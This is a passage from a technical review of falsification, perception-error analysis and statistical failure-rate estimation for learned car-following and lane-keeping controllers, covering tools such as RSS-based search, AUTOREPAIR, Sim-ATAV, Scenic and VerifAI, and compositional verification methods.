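The results for neural controllers are erratic. On one requirement for a neural network benchmark, the language model found a violation on its first attempt in every search, while FReaK needed 192 simulations. On another requirement for the same benchmark, the language model found a violation in one of 10 searches, although random inputs always produced one. The public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, which would make its first-attempt successes less impressive.

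Search has become much faster on standard benchmarks, but there is less evidence about learned car-following controllers. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) studied eight of the systems that Song and colleagues had used. They compared the structure of the cruise control and lane-keeping models, but to save computing time they ran their first falsification experiment on fuel control, a wind turbine and a steam condenser.

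Replacing a classical controller with a network does not always make the model more complicated, so added complexity is a weak explanation for why learned controllers are hard to test. In this comparison, the cruise control model grows from 390 to 591 blocks, but the lane-keeping model shrinks from 604 to 210.

### Searching for violations of the RSS rules

The searches described so far treat every violation as a failure of the controlled car. If another driver swerves into it, they report a failure that no controller could have avoided. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) therefore search for runs in which the controlled car breaks the RSS rules.

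They write the RSS response to a short gap (limited acceleration, then braking) as an STL formula and add similar formulas for sideways movement.

In the simulations, a car with a camera, radar and laser scanner drives on a straight three-lane highway with two other vehicles that manoeuvre at random. For comparison, the simulations also use a plain collision rule, under which the car fails if it comes within fixed distances of the other vehicles.

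| How the program chose the runs | Runs | Runs that broke RSS | Runs that broke the collision rule | Runs that broke only RSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 1,000 | 229 | 594 | 19 |
| Search against the collision rule | 1,000 | 594 | 980 | 20 |
| Search against RSS | 350 | 58 | 300 | 1 |

In the random runs, 384 of the 594 violations of the collision rule involved no breach of RSS, so an engineer looking for faults in the car's own behaviour can set them aside. A collision rule would miss the 19 runs that broke only RSS, in which the car drove irresponsibly but did not collide.

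The rules also help diagnose failures, because the robustness shows which part of the formula the car violated most. In 33 of the 229 breaches, the worst violation was too much forward acceleration, and in 36 it was too little braking. Most of the others involved sideways movement. In one run, the car accelerated too hard during its reaction time and braked only after it had detected the vehicle ahead.

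Using RSS as the target of the search worked less well than using it to sort the results. Only 17 percent of the runs in the search against RSS broke the rules, compared with 23 percent of random runs and 59 percent of runs in the search against the collision rule. The RSS formula mixes distances, speeds and accelerations, so its robustness may guide the search poorly, for the same reason that the robustness of a combined distance and lane limit did. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe ForeSee, a tool made for this problem, which measures the margin for some parts of a formula and treats the rest as true or false.

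The counts also depend on values that Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose for demonstration. They assume the following car can brake at 4 m/s² and the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s². With these values, the RSS formula requires no gap at all when both cars travel at 20 m/s. If the lead vehicle could brake at 8 m/s², the formula would require 47 metres. More realistic values would probably turn many of the runs that passed into violations.

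### Repairing a controller with its own failures

A counterexample shows that a controller needs to change, but not how. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that corrects the failed runs and retrains the network on them. Its example is a following vehicle that must stay more than 5 metres behind the lead vehicle, the same lower limit as in the band, but brakes too late and comes too close.

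The program finds when the distance was too short. It then searches for a patch, a short stretch of acceleration commands that replaces the network's commands just before or during that period. A good patch makes the run safe while changing the commands as little as possible. In the example, the patch makes the follower brake earlier. The program reruns the simulation with the patch, repeats the process if a new violation appears later in the run, and adds the corrected run to the training data.

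Lyu and colleagues tested this on two small cruise control networks which, unlike those of Song and colleagues, learned from recorded examples instead of by reinforcement. Each had to keep a safe distance and stay below a speed of 30 for 50 seconds. The program found the failures in 10,000 random runs, without using an optimiser to search for them. Each failure usually has several good patches, so the researchers compared three ways of choosing one. The table shows how many of 1,000 new runs were safe.

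| Choice of patch | First network (%) | Second network (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Patch that only just satisfies the requirement | 76.0 | 96.7 |
| Patch closest to the original commands | 97.9 | 81.9 |
| Random patch | 97.1 | 72.3 |

The first method reduced the second network's unsafe runs from 159 to 33, but it increased the first network's from 26 to 240. None of the three methods improved both networks. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the retraining may explain such setbacks and recommend trying other settings. Retraining adjusts the whole network, so it can fix the recorded failures while making previously safe behaviour unsafe. An engineer therefore has to test a repaired controller from the beginning and be prepared to keep the old one.

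The repair also takes a lot of computing time. Each run of the second network took over 9 minutes to repair on average, so all 1,800 runs took about 280 hours. The repair did not noticeably slow the car this network drove, so driving more slowly does not explain the extra safety.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

The main objection to falsification is that a search that finds no violation does not prove that the controller is safe. Hekmatnejad and colleagues accept this and explain that no general algorithm can decide whether every run of such a system satisfies its requirement. S-TaLiRo found no violation in 60 searches on the TD3 network, so an engineer who had used only that tool might have approved an unsafe controller.

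Falsification is useful for finding faults, whatever an unsuccessful search may mean. A successful search produces a specific lead vehicle profile that anyone can replay to see what went wrong or use as training data. The search needs only a simulator, whereas a proof for a complex learned controller is often infeasible.

Akazaki and colleagues write that a search that finds no failure suggests correctness "to some extent". The strength of that evidence depends on whether the same search has found failures in similar controllers. SOAR never found a violation in any of the four cruise controllers, although all four have them, so its results there are not evidence of correctness. The results for the DDPG lane-keeping network are stronger evidence, because four optimisers ran 36,000 simulations on it without finding a failure, while the same optimisers found failures in three other networks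 for the same car in 354 of 360 searches.

That is good evidence that the DDPG network keeps the lane better under these inputs. It does not give a failure rate, because an optimiser selected the runs, and estimating a probability requires runs drawn at random from realistic traffic. It also does not cover failures that start in a camera network, since these controllers receive their measurements directly.

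## Following a car by camera when perception makes mistakes

A vehicle that follows another by camera has to estimate the distance between them, and its controller can only hold that estimate at the target. Any lasting error in the estimate therefore becomes an error in the actual spacing.

### From a wrong estimate to a wrong distance

Take a follower that aims for 10 metres, the middle of the band, and sets its acceleration (in m/s²) with the formula

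acceleration = 0.25·(measured distance − 10) + 1·(lead vehicle's speed − own speed)

The two gains are invented for this example. Both cars travel at 10 m/s, 10 metres apart, when the network begins to overestimate the distance by 3 metres. The measured distance jumps to 13 metres, so the follower starts to accelerate, initially at 0.75 m/s². The true distance is 9.2 metres after two seconds, 8.2 after four and 7.3 after eight. It settles at 7 metres, where the measured distance is 10, the speeds match and the formula gives zero acceleration.

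The gap between the cars never shrinks faster than 0.55 m/s, so a passenger would hardly notice. In the follower's data, the margin inside the band is now 5 metres, the largest possible, but the true margin is 2 metres.

Errors in speed have a similar effect. If the follower overestimates the lead vehicle's speed by 0.5 m/s, the two terms of the formula cancel at a true distance of 8 metres.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups perception errors by their consequences. A distance or speed error that makes a dangerous situation look safe belongs with missed detections, because in both cases the car may fail to brake. An error that makes a safe situation look dangerous belongs with false detections and causes unnecessary braking. If the following car must keep its distance between a lower and an upper limit, the first kind of error can bring it too close to the car ahead, and the second can leave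 it too far behind.

A constant error in the cross-track estimate moves the car off centre by the same amount. A constant error in the heading estimate matters more at high speed. Under the Stanley formula, it makes the car settle at an offset of v·tan(error)/K. With K at 1 per second and an error of 2 degrees, the offset is 0.35 metres at 10 m/s and 0.70 metres at 20 m/s. The larger offset is slightly more than the 0.668 metres that the car studied by Ghalan and colleagues had to spare.

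A lane error can also affect the following distance, because the follower must identify which vehicle is in its own lane. An error of 2 degrees in the lane's direction shifts the estimated lane by 2.1 metres at 60 metres ahead. This can place the lead vehicle in the next lane, and the follower then drives as if the network had not detected that vehicle.

### One second without the lead vehicle

Suppose both cars travel at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the follower takes half a second to react. If the lead car brakes to a stop and the network detects it throughout, the follower travels 5 metres before it starts braking and stops 5 metres behind the lead car, at the lower limit of the band.

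Now suppose the network loses the lead vehicle for one second, just as that vehicle starts to brake, and the follower holds its speed. When detection returns, the gap is 7 metres and the follower is closing at 6 m/s. Half a second later, when the follower's brakes take effect, the gap is 3.25 metres and the lead vehicle has almost stopped. The follower hits it at 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h. To avoid the collision, the follower would have needed a gap of more than 15 metres, the upper limit of the band, when the lead vehicle started to brake.

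The result is worse if the controller assumes the road is empty when perception misses the lead vehicle. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² until its brakes act, it crashes at 12.5 m/s, faster than it was travelling when the lead vehicle began to brake.

Shorter losses can also cause crashes. In highway simulations with a laser scanner, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that losing the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 m/s, a car travels 18 metres in that time.

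The same loss would do no harm if the lead vehicle and the follower both held their speeds. *PEM* (2023) makes the general point that the effect of a perception error, such as a missed detection, depends on when it happens and how it develops.

### Why lasting errors do more harm than independent ones

Distance errors that keep changing sign mostly cancel, as steering errors do. The table shows the remaining spacing error for the follower that aims for a 10-metre gap. The network's distance error has a standard deviation of 3 metres and holds each value for a while before jumping to an unrelated one. The follower measures the relative speed correctly.

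| Average time between jumps (s) | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | No jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the true distance (m) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

A test on separate images would give all four networks the same score. Independent errors cause more trouble if the follower calculates relative speed from successive distances, because a 3-metre jump in measured distance over a tenth of a second then looks like a relative speed of 30 m/s. Engineers can smooth the measurements, but smoothing adds delay.

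The difference is far larger for missed detections. Suppose a network processes ten images a second and misses the lead vehicle in 10 percent of them. If the misses are independent, the network misses the vehicle for at least one second, or ten images in a row, about once in 35 years of continuous driving. If each miss has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, and the network still misses 10 percent overall, this happens about every 26 seconds.

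Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested this on Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They bypassed its perception software and gave it the true positions of other vehicles, but removed the lead vehicle from the data for random intervals. They varied the share of time it was missing and the average length of the intervals, up to 10 seconds. Apollo followed a vehicle averaging 7, 10 or 15 m/s to a red light, with at least 30 runs for each setting.

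More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the system detected the vehicle about 75 percent of the time. The length of the longest interval between detections mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every interval was short.

Frequent short errors can still cause harm. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and Apollo detected them in every image, but sometimes treated them as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50 percent, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. A lead vehicle is already in the follower's path, so predicting its path matters less, but Piazzoni and colleagues suggest that a car cutting in could cause the same problem.

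Whether perception errors are independent from image to image depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) compares two causes of errors in locating an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can count as independent, but errors caused by the car's own reflective surface recur for as long as the car is in view. A safety argument that multiplies the probabilities of single errors is therefore reasonable for rain but far too optimistic for the reflective car.

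### A follower that loses the distance at random

Yan and colleagues put random misses, noise and lasting bias into one set of equations. The state has two parts: x₁ is the desired distance minus the actual distance, and x₂ is the follower's speed minus the lead vehicle's. With u as the follower's acceleration, one step of 0.01 seconds is

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.01·x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + 0.01·u(k)

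The controller receives the measurement

y(k) = C_i·x(k) + D_i·w(k) + E_i·v(k)

where w is random noise, v is a bias of limited size, and the matrices D_i and E_i set how strongly each affects the measurement. The index i is 1 during normal detection and 0 during a miss. C₁ passes on both parts of the state, while C₀ sets the distance part to zero and keeps the relative speed. A miss in this model is therefore milder than losing the lead vehicle altogether, because the follower can still match its speed.

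Detection switches on and off as a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present one:

| Present step | Next step is a miss | Next step is a detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Detection | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these values, the system misses the distance 40 percent of the time, but the average miss lasts only 0.033 seconds. About one miss in a million lasts 0.4 seconds, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵ lasts a full second. The test therefore includes almost none of the long misses that matter most.

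The stability theorem uses a measure of error, V = xᵀP_i·x, with one positive definite matrix P_i for detection and one for misses. The follower is stable if such matrices exist and, for both values of i,

Σ_j p_ij·A_iᵀ·P_j·A_i − P_i < 0

Here p_ij is the probability of switching from i to j, A_i describes how the state changes over one step under the controller, and "< 0" means negative definite. Without noise and bias, the average of V over the possible next steps is then always smaller than its present value. Noise and bias add at most a constant a, which gives

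average of next V ≤ (1 − c)·V + a

for some c between 0 and 1. Repeating this step after step brings the average of V down to at most a/c, so the mean square of the spacing error eventually stays below a fixed number.

That number limits an average over all possible runs, while the band requirement applies to every moment of each run. Suppose the target is 10 metres and the mean square error is 1 square metre. A follower that keeps exactly 10 metres for 99 percent of the time and touches the lead vehicle for the other 1 percent has this error. In general, a mean square error of 1 square metre allows the follower to be outside the band up to 4 percent of the time.

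Small risks also add up over a drive. If the chance of leaving the band is 0.1 percent in each minute, independent of the other minutes, it is 45 percent over ten hours. The noise in the model is unbounded, so no finite band can be guaranteed forever, although with very little noise the first violation might not occur within the car's lifetime.

Yan and colleagues also designed a controller that limits the accumulated spacing error and control effort to a multiple of the accumulated noise and bias, plus a constant. In 200 runs from a starting distance of 10 metres, it settled smoothly at the desired distance. With the same misses, the Intelligent Driver Model failed to settle, and some of its runs entered the collision zone.

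The test is narrow because the lead vehicle always travels at 5 m/s and the bias in the distance is only 1 centimetre. The target distance of 5 metres is also the lower limit of the band, so tiny fluctuations could take even a successful follower outside it. The equations show that a 3-metre overestimate would make this controller settle 2 metres behind the lead vehicle.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) applies a similar model to adaptive cruise control. In this model, the system is uncontrollable during a missed detection, but a suitable controller can still stabilise it on average because detection returns often enough.

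Guaranteeing a limit on the spacing error requires a limit on the perception error. In *Feedback from Pixels*, Abu-Khalaf, Karaman and Rus (2021) prove such a guarantee for a following car that never estimates the distance. A network uses the camera image to generate an image of the lead vehicle at the desired distance, and the controller acts on the difference between the two images. If the error in the generated image always stays below some limit, the spacing error eventually stays below a limit too.

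This could support a band requirement if the second limit were less than 5 metres and the follower also stayed in the band before the limit took effect. But the proof assumes the limit on the network's error instead of establishing it. The model also assumes the lead vehicle settles at a steady speed, so it does not cover sudden braking.

### Following with one fisheye camera

*End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a learned follower on real cars. Its camera has a horizontal field of view of 216 degrees, which keeps the lead vehicle in view on sharp turns. The network converts a series of images into ten points for the follower to pass through over the next three seconds.

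The researchers trained the network by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. The expert was another automatic following system, which used precise satellite positioning in both cars and a radio link between them. It supplied 26,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing, along with the correct path and the lead vehicle's position and speed. On the road, the trained network used neither the satellite positioning nor the radio link.

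A network trained this way can learn to rely on the wrong information, a problem known as causal confusion. This network converts each image into an overhead map and lines up earlier maps with the follower's present position. Trees and kerbs shift between the maps by the distance the follower has moved, which reveals its past speed. In the training data, a car usually continues at much the same speed, so a network can predict accurately by continuing the past motion. On the road, it may then keep going when the lead vehicle brakes.

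Zhang and colleagues trained the network to mark the parts of each image that show the lead vehicle and discard everything else before making the map. They also selected earlier images by how far the lead vehicle had travelled rather than by elapsed time. A follower waiting in traffic therefore still has images that show the path the lead vehicle took.

The test route was 1.5 kilometres long and included straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts. The lead vehicle stayed below 6 m/s, and the target distance was 4 metres plus the distance travelled in 0.5 seconds. At 20 km/h, that is 6.8 metres, just above the 6.7 metres that Regulation 157 requires. The table compares the system with one that trains perception and planning separately, and with another that uses hand-written rules and also receives data from radar and a radio link.

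| Error (m) | End-to-end | Separate training | Rules, radar and radio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, along the road | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Largest, along the road | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Average, sideways | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Largest, sideways | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

With a single camera, the end-to-end system performed roughly as well as the one with radar and radio, but its errors were larger when the lead vehicle changed speed suddenly. In emergency braking from 5 m/s, its largest error was 2 metres and it stopped 3 metres behind the lead vehicle, while the separately trained system stopped 2.08 metres behind. When the lead vehicle accelerated from rest to 20 km/h, the end-to-end system fell up to 4.23 metres behind its target but caught up, while the separately trained system lost track of the vehicle.

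These results show that a camera follower can keep within a few metres of its target at low speed. They do not show how often it fails. Stopping distances are also 36 times as long at 30 m/s as at 5 m/s. The band would be an unsuitable test too, because the target distance is below 5 metres when the car is slower than 2 m/s.

### Searching over appearance and traffic together

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) varies appearance and traffic in the same search, because a search that varies only the lead vehicle's motion cannot find a failure caused by its colour. The paper's framework, Sim-ATAV, uses Webots to generate camera images, the SqueezeDet network to detect cars and pedestrians, and a simple controller that brakes or steers to avoid a collision.

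In the scenario, the controlled car approaches a stopped car while a pedestrian crosses between parked vehicles. The program can change the colours and models of five cars, the pedestrian's clothes, the fog, two starting positions and the pedestrian's speed. Even with only four values for each position and for the speed, there are 31.25 billion combinations.

Sim-ATAV begins with a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every pair of values at least once. 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs, such as a white stopped car and fog. The program then takes the most promising tests and uses falsification to adjust the positions and the pedestrian's speed. It searches for a robustness close to zero, where the car barely hits or barely misses something, because a designer learns more from a crash that a small change would have prevented.

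In one of the 47 tests, SqueezeDet repeatedly failed to detect a white car ahead, but the controlled car steered round it. The search then kept the same car colours and models, changed the positions and speed, and found a rear-end collision. Testing the network on separate images could have revealed the missed detections, but not which of them would cause a crash.

Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, this combined method came closer to zero robustness on average than random testing or a covering array followed by random testing. But 47 tests that cover all pairs of values cannot cover all groups of three, because three cars with five possible colours each have 125 colour combinations. Tuncali and colleagues used no radar or laser scanner, so their car depended more on the network than many real cars would.

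The later paper *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) uses a temporal logic to state requirements on how a detector's output changes over time. One requirement is that an object detected with more than 80 percent confidence, away from the image edges, must also appear in the previous image with more than 70 percent confidence. A program can check this without knowing what is actually in the scene, so the check also works on the road. It detects flickering but not a steady 3-metre overestimate, which is consistent from one image to the next.

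In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to correct perception errors as the car drives. They simulated a car keeping its lane behind another car in 54 combinations of three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. When LaneNet detected the lanes and a network called YOLO detected the lead vehicle, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The other five weather conditions were deliberately extreme, so the 45 failures don't show how often such a car would fail in practice.

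The method trains another network to list the true states that could have produced each measurement, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. Suppose the original network overestimates distances by 0 to 3 metres. A measurement of 13 metres could then mean a true distance of 10 to 13 metres, so the controller assumes 10. A follower aiming for a 10-metre gap would settle between 10 and 13 metres, rather than the 7 to 10 metres it would keep without the correction.

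The correction made 33 of the 45 failed runs safe and added 2.8 percent to the driving time on average. Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works if the list includes the true state, but in separate test data the list included it 91.2 percent of the time. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to lists that omitted the true state. The correction made all 15 failed runs safe with one steering controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. The speed controller was the same in all three cases, so many of the remaining failures may have been lane departures, although the published results do not separate these from collisions.

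## Estimating how often the follower fails in simulated scenarios

To estimate a failure rate, an engineer has to state which situations occur and how often, draw runs at random from that description, and count the failures. A search for failures does not give this rate.

### A program that describes traffic

Scenic is a programming language for such descriptions. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over traffic scenes, and a computer can draw any number of different scenes from it. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The program specifies a distribution for the distance between cars and places the scene at random on any three-lane road in a city.

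For a test of car following, a program could choose a road at random from a map, make it rain in 10 percent of runs, and draw the starting gap from 8 to 12 metres. It could also give the lead vehicle a behaviour, a rule that sets its actions at each time step. The lead vehicle might keep to its lane at a speed drawn from 7 to 10 m/s and brake at a random moment. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar program, in which the controlled car drives straight across a randomly chosen four-way intersection and starts to brake for other objects at a distance drawn from 10 to 20 metres.

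VerifAI, a toolkit the Berkeley group also uses for falsification, draws scenes from such a program and sends them to a simulator. It checks the requirement on each recorded run and saves the scene in a table of safe or failed runs. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses it on seven scenarios, requiring the centre of the controlled car to stay at least 5 metres from the centre of every other vehicle. The lower limit of the band is also 5 metres, but here the way of measuring the distance is specified.

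VerifAI can also direct its sampling towards failures. Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals only for a sampler that spreads its draws almost evenly over all scenes, because the standard intervals are valid only for random draws.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one in statistical model checking, gives a number of independent runs that is always enough for a chosen precision:

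number of runs ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2·ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one. For an error of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 738 runs. For an error of 0.01 at the same confidence, it gives 18,445, because dividing the error by five multiplies the number of runs by 25.

According to Viswanadha and colleagues, one run in a realistic simulator can take a minute or more. At one minute each, 738 runs take about 12 hours and 18,445 runs take nearly 13 days. Running five simulations at once gave them 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in the same time. The extra runs narrowed the 95 percent confidence intervals to between 44 and 61 percent of their former width.

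An error of 0.01 is still too large for rare failures. If a follower fails once in 1,000 drives, the error is ten times the quantity that the engineer wants to know. When no run fails, an exact calculation gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality. A follower with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 percent:

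upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 120 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.5 percent, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 11 percent. The bound does not apply directly to Autoware's 120 runs without a collision, because they were repeats of selected cases rather than independent draws from traffic.

To show with the same confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, an engineer needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For one in a million, the engineer needs about 3 million runs, or 25,000 hours of driving if each run lasts 30 seconds. The engineer also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the result looks good enough will sometimes stop during a lucky streak, and the stated confidence will then be too high.

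### Building a long drive from short stretches

Long drives take a lot of computation to simulate, and many contain the same kinds of road. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore split long simulations into shorter ones and stitched the results together. Pomalapally and colleagues developed the idea further. They simulate straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves separately, then use the recorded runs to estimate results for whole drives that they never simulated.

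Suppose that 2 percent of cars fail on a straight road and that 5 percent of those that survive it fail at the next intersection. The probability of a failure somewhere on the drive is

1 − (1 − 0.02)·(1 − 0.05) = 0.069

The result is slightly less than the sum of 0.07, because the cars that failed on the straight road never reach the intersection.

The difficulty is that the 5 percent has to be the rate for cars that arrive from the straight road. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) prove the multiplication rule, provided that the cars that survive one stretch meet the starting conditions under which the failure limit for the next stretch holds.

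One of their examples shows how much this matters. A network estimates the position of a simulated model race car from laser measurements, and the car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes too long. The car starts in the centre and faces straight ahead with a probability of at least 90 percent. On a track with a right turn, two straights and another right turn, it fails with a probability of at most 6.0 percent. Replacing only the last turn with a left turn raises this bound to 51.4 percent, yet the bound for four left turns in a row is 33.8 percent. These figures imply that, in the worst case, the car fails at least 48 percent of the time on the left turn after the two straights. Measuring left turns only from a central start would have badly underestimated the risk.

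Pomalapally and colleagues correct for the difference by weighting the recorded runs:

weight = (how common the run's starting state is among cars leaving the previous stretch) / (how common it is among the simulated starts)

In an invented example, half of the intersection runs start at 8 m/s and 2 percent of them fail. The other half start at 12 m/s and 8 percent fail, so the unweighted failure rate is 5 percent. If 80 percent of cars leave the straight road at 12 m/s, the fast runs get a weight of 1.6 and the slow runs 0.4, and the weighted rate is 6.8 percent. This raises the failure probability for the whole drive from 6.9 to 8.7 percent.

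Weighting works only if the two sets of states overlap. If every simulated intersection run had started at 8 m/s, weighting the runs could not show what happens at 12 m/s. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore vary the starting speeds and headings widely. They estimate how common each state is by replacing every recorded state with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. This works for a few quantities, such as speed, position and heading, but poorly for hundreds, so it could not compare camera images directly.

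The method also assumes that the controller's command depends only on the current state. The fisheye follower that Zhang and colleagues tested uses earlier images as well, so an engineer would have to include those images in its starting state.

### Requirements that depend on history

Splitting a drive is harder when the requirement is not memoryless, as with the rule against driving slowly for more than three steps in a row. A car that drives slowly for the last two steps of the straight road and the first two steps of the intersection breaks the rule, even though it passes on each stretch separately.

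Pomalapally and colleagues write the requirement as an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as it reads a run. For the slow-driving rule, the state is the current number of consecutive slow steps. The program calculates how many cars leave the first stretch in each state, then reads the recorded intersection runs again from each of those states, without needing new simulations.

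Suppose that 90 percent of cars leave the straight road with a count of zero and 10 percent with a count of two. If 5 percent of intersection runs break the rule from a count of zero and 30 percent from a count of two, the overall rate is 7.5 percent. Starting every intersection run from zero would give an estimate of 5 percent. The same approach works for a band that lets the follower exceed 15 metres for up to 2 seconds. The automaton then records how much of the 2 seconds the follower has used.

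A drive can also contain random choices. If the next stretch is equally likely to be a curve or an intersection, the program averages the two results. If several stretches come in random order, it averages the results over every possible order. The number of orders grows quickly, from six for three stretches to more than 3.6 million for ten.

### How uncertainty adds up

An estimate for the whole drive carries the margins of error of the estimates it combines. Suppose the rates of 2 and 5 percent come from 1,000 runs each. The exact upper bounds at 97.5 percent confidence are about 3.1 and 6.5 percent. If the two sets of runs are independent, the probability that both bounds are correct is at least 0.975², or about 95 percent. The upper bound for the drive is then 9.4 percent, compared with the estimate of 6.9 percent.

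Weighting widens the margin of error further, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the result. In the example with weights of 1.6 and 0.4, 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 735 unweighted ones. Pomalapally and colleagues report no confidence intervals for their combined estimates, so the only evidence of their accuracy is a comparison with simulations of whole drives.

### Results for a neural driver

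The driver in that comparison was the MetaDrive simulator's built-in expert, a neural controller trained for general driving. Pomalapally and colleagues tested it on seven drives against four speed and steering requirements that it had not been trained to meet. They simulated 1,000 runs of each kind of stretch and, for comparison, 1,000 of each whole drive. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each requirement, first for whole drives and then as estimated from the stretches. S is a straight road, X an intersection, O a roundabout and C a curve.

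| Drive | At most one near-stop | No long slow period | Fast, slow, fast | Sustained steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S, X | 66.5 / 67.1 | 67.5 / 70.7 | 35.8 / 33.3 | 56.8 / 53.1 |
| S, X, S | 60.0 / 67.0 | 65.2 / 69.0 | 39.3 / 35.2 | 62.8 / 54.8 |
| S, O, C | 38.9 / 45.1 | 43.1 / 47.4 | 55.7 / 57.8 | 96.3 / 99.6 |
| C, S, X, S | 53.8 / 61.6 | 56.7 / 62.1 | 47.2 / 41.9 | 71.8 / 66.1 |
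| C, X, S, X, C | 35.5 / 38.5 | 38.2 / 38.2 | 61.5 / 65.8 | 84.2 / 87.3 |
| S, then one of C, X, O | 97.7 / 95.1 | 98.0 / 95.8 | 1.3 / 4.2 | 25.5 / 23.8 |
| S, then C, X, O in random order | 89.1 / 87.8 | 91.5 / 89.4 | 32.5 / 31.0 | 31.0 / 42.6 |

The two numbers differ by 3.9 percentage points on average. Eight of the 28 differences are larger than 4.4 points, a gap that chance alone would rarely exceed between two simple estimates from 1,000 runs each. The largest, 11.6 points, is for sustained steering in random order. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the end states of one stretch and the start states of the next.

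The direction of the errors is more worrying than their size, because combining the results from separate stretches usually made the driver look safer than it was. For the two safety requirements (near-stops and slow driving) on the five drives with a fixed order, the combined estimate was too favourable in nine of ten cases. On the drive C, S, X, S, the estimated failure rate for near-stops was 38 percent, compared with 46 percent from whole drives.

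The 97.7 percent in the sixth row is also odd. A third of those drives should consist of a straight road and an intersection, and only 66.5 percent of such drives avoided a second near-stop, so the average could not exceed 89 percent even if the other two kinds never failed. The drives with random choices probably used different roads or starting conditions, so their results are not directly comparable with the first five rows.

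The saving comes from short runs and from using them more than once. In 15 minutes, the stretches yielded an average of 14.6 times as many runs as whole drives did. For the drive C, S, X, S, there were 14,871 short runs and 753 long ones. Compared with the earlier estimates by the same method, the 15-minute estimates were off by an average of 2.9 points with stretches and 3.9 points with whole drives. The advantage was largest for drives in random order, where only 20 whole drives fit into 15 minutes. For the fast-slow-fast requirement, whole drives gave an error of 27.5 points after 15 minutes and 18.8 points after an hour, while stretches were within 1.4 points after 15 minutes.

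Each of the four kinds of stretch had those 15 minutes, and all four ran in parallel. When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total computing time for a single drive, the average errors were 3.8 and 3.9 points. Splitting the road is therefore worthwhile for testing many drives made of the same stretches, or when several computers are available.

### Splitting the car instead of the road

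ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, divides the car into components. Each component has a contract that states what it guarantees under certain assumptions. An engineer can support a contract with simulations, a proof checked by the theorem prover Lean, or an assumption taken from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then combines the contracts into a guarantee for the whole car.

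In the first case study, a car with automatic emergency braking must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. The manufacturer guarantees that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. It gives no guarantee for the camera.

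When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the middle one must be too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this, which settled about 35 percent of the scenes without simulation. They spent 8 hours of simulation on the rest and compared the result with 8 hours of testing on all scenes:

| | Tests only | Proof and tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
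| Scenes drawn | 4,153 | 6,329 |
| Scenes simulated | 4,153 | 4,177 |
| Scenes discarded | 559 | 810 |
| Scenes with a distance error above 0.1 m | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for accurate perception (%) | 92.55 | 95.59 |
| Lower bound for keeping the distance (%) | 91.55 | 94.59 |

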